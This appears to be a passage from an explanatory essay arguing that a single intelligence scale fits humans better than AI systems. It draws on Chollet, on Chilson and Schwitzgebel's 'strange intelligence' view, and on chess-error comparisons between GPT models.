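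The factor also depends on which machines one includes. Stockfish would come first in chess and score zero on a vocabulary test, so adding many specialised programs could make the correlations disappear. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, and one could calculate a general factor of fitness from their results. But one couldn't use this factor to predict how a human body would cope on Venus, or to compare runners with cars and boats.

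In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so any single score for overall intelligence is partly arbitrary. Suppose a person scores 60 for both mathematics and handling objects, while a machine scores 100 for mathematics and 10 for handling objects. The person has the higher average, 60 to 55, if the two skills count equally, but the machine leads by 70 to 60 if mathematics counts double.

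They also warn against judging a machine by one test. People who score high on an IQ test may have other abilities too, but the same need not be true of machines. A strange mistake is also poor evidence of low intelligence. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. By the same reasoning, a model that overlooks a check in chess may still be very capable at other things.

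The argument is weaker when one system is better at everything. GPT-5 made fewer illegal moves than GPT-3.5 in all three groups of chess positions, so it ranks higher under any weighting of the groups. The argument is also weaker for people. Their abilities correlate, so sensible weightings will put most people in roughly the same order. A single scale can therefore work reasonably well for people and still have no definite place for a machine whose abilities follow a different pattern. Even if Yudkowsky's line correctly shows the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, it may have no single point for a language model.
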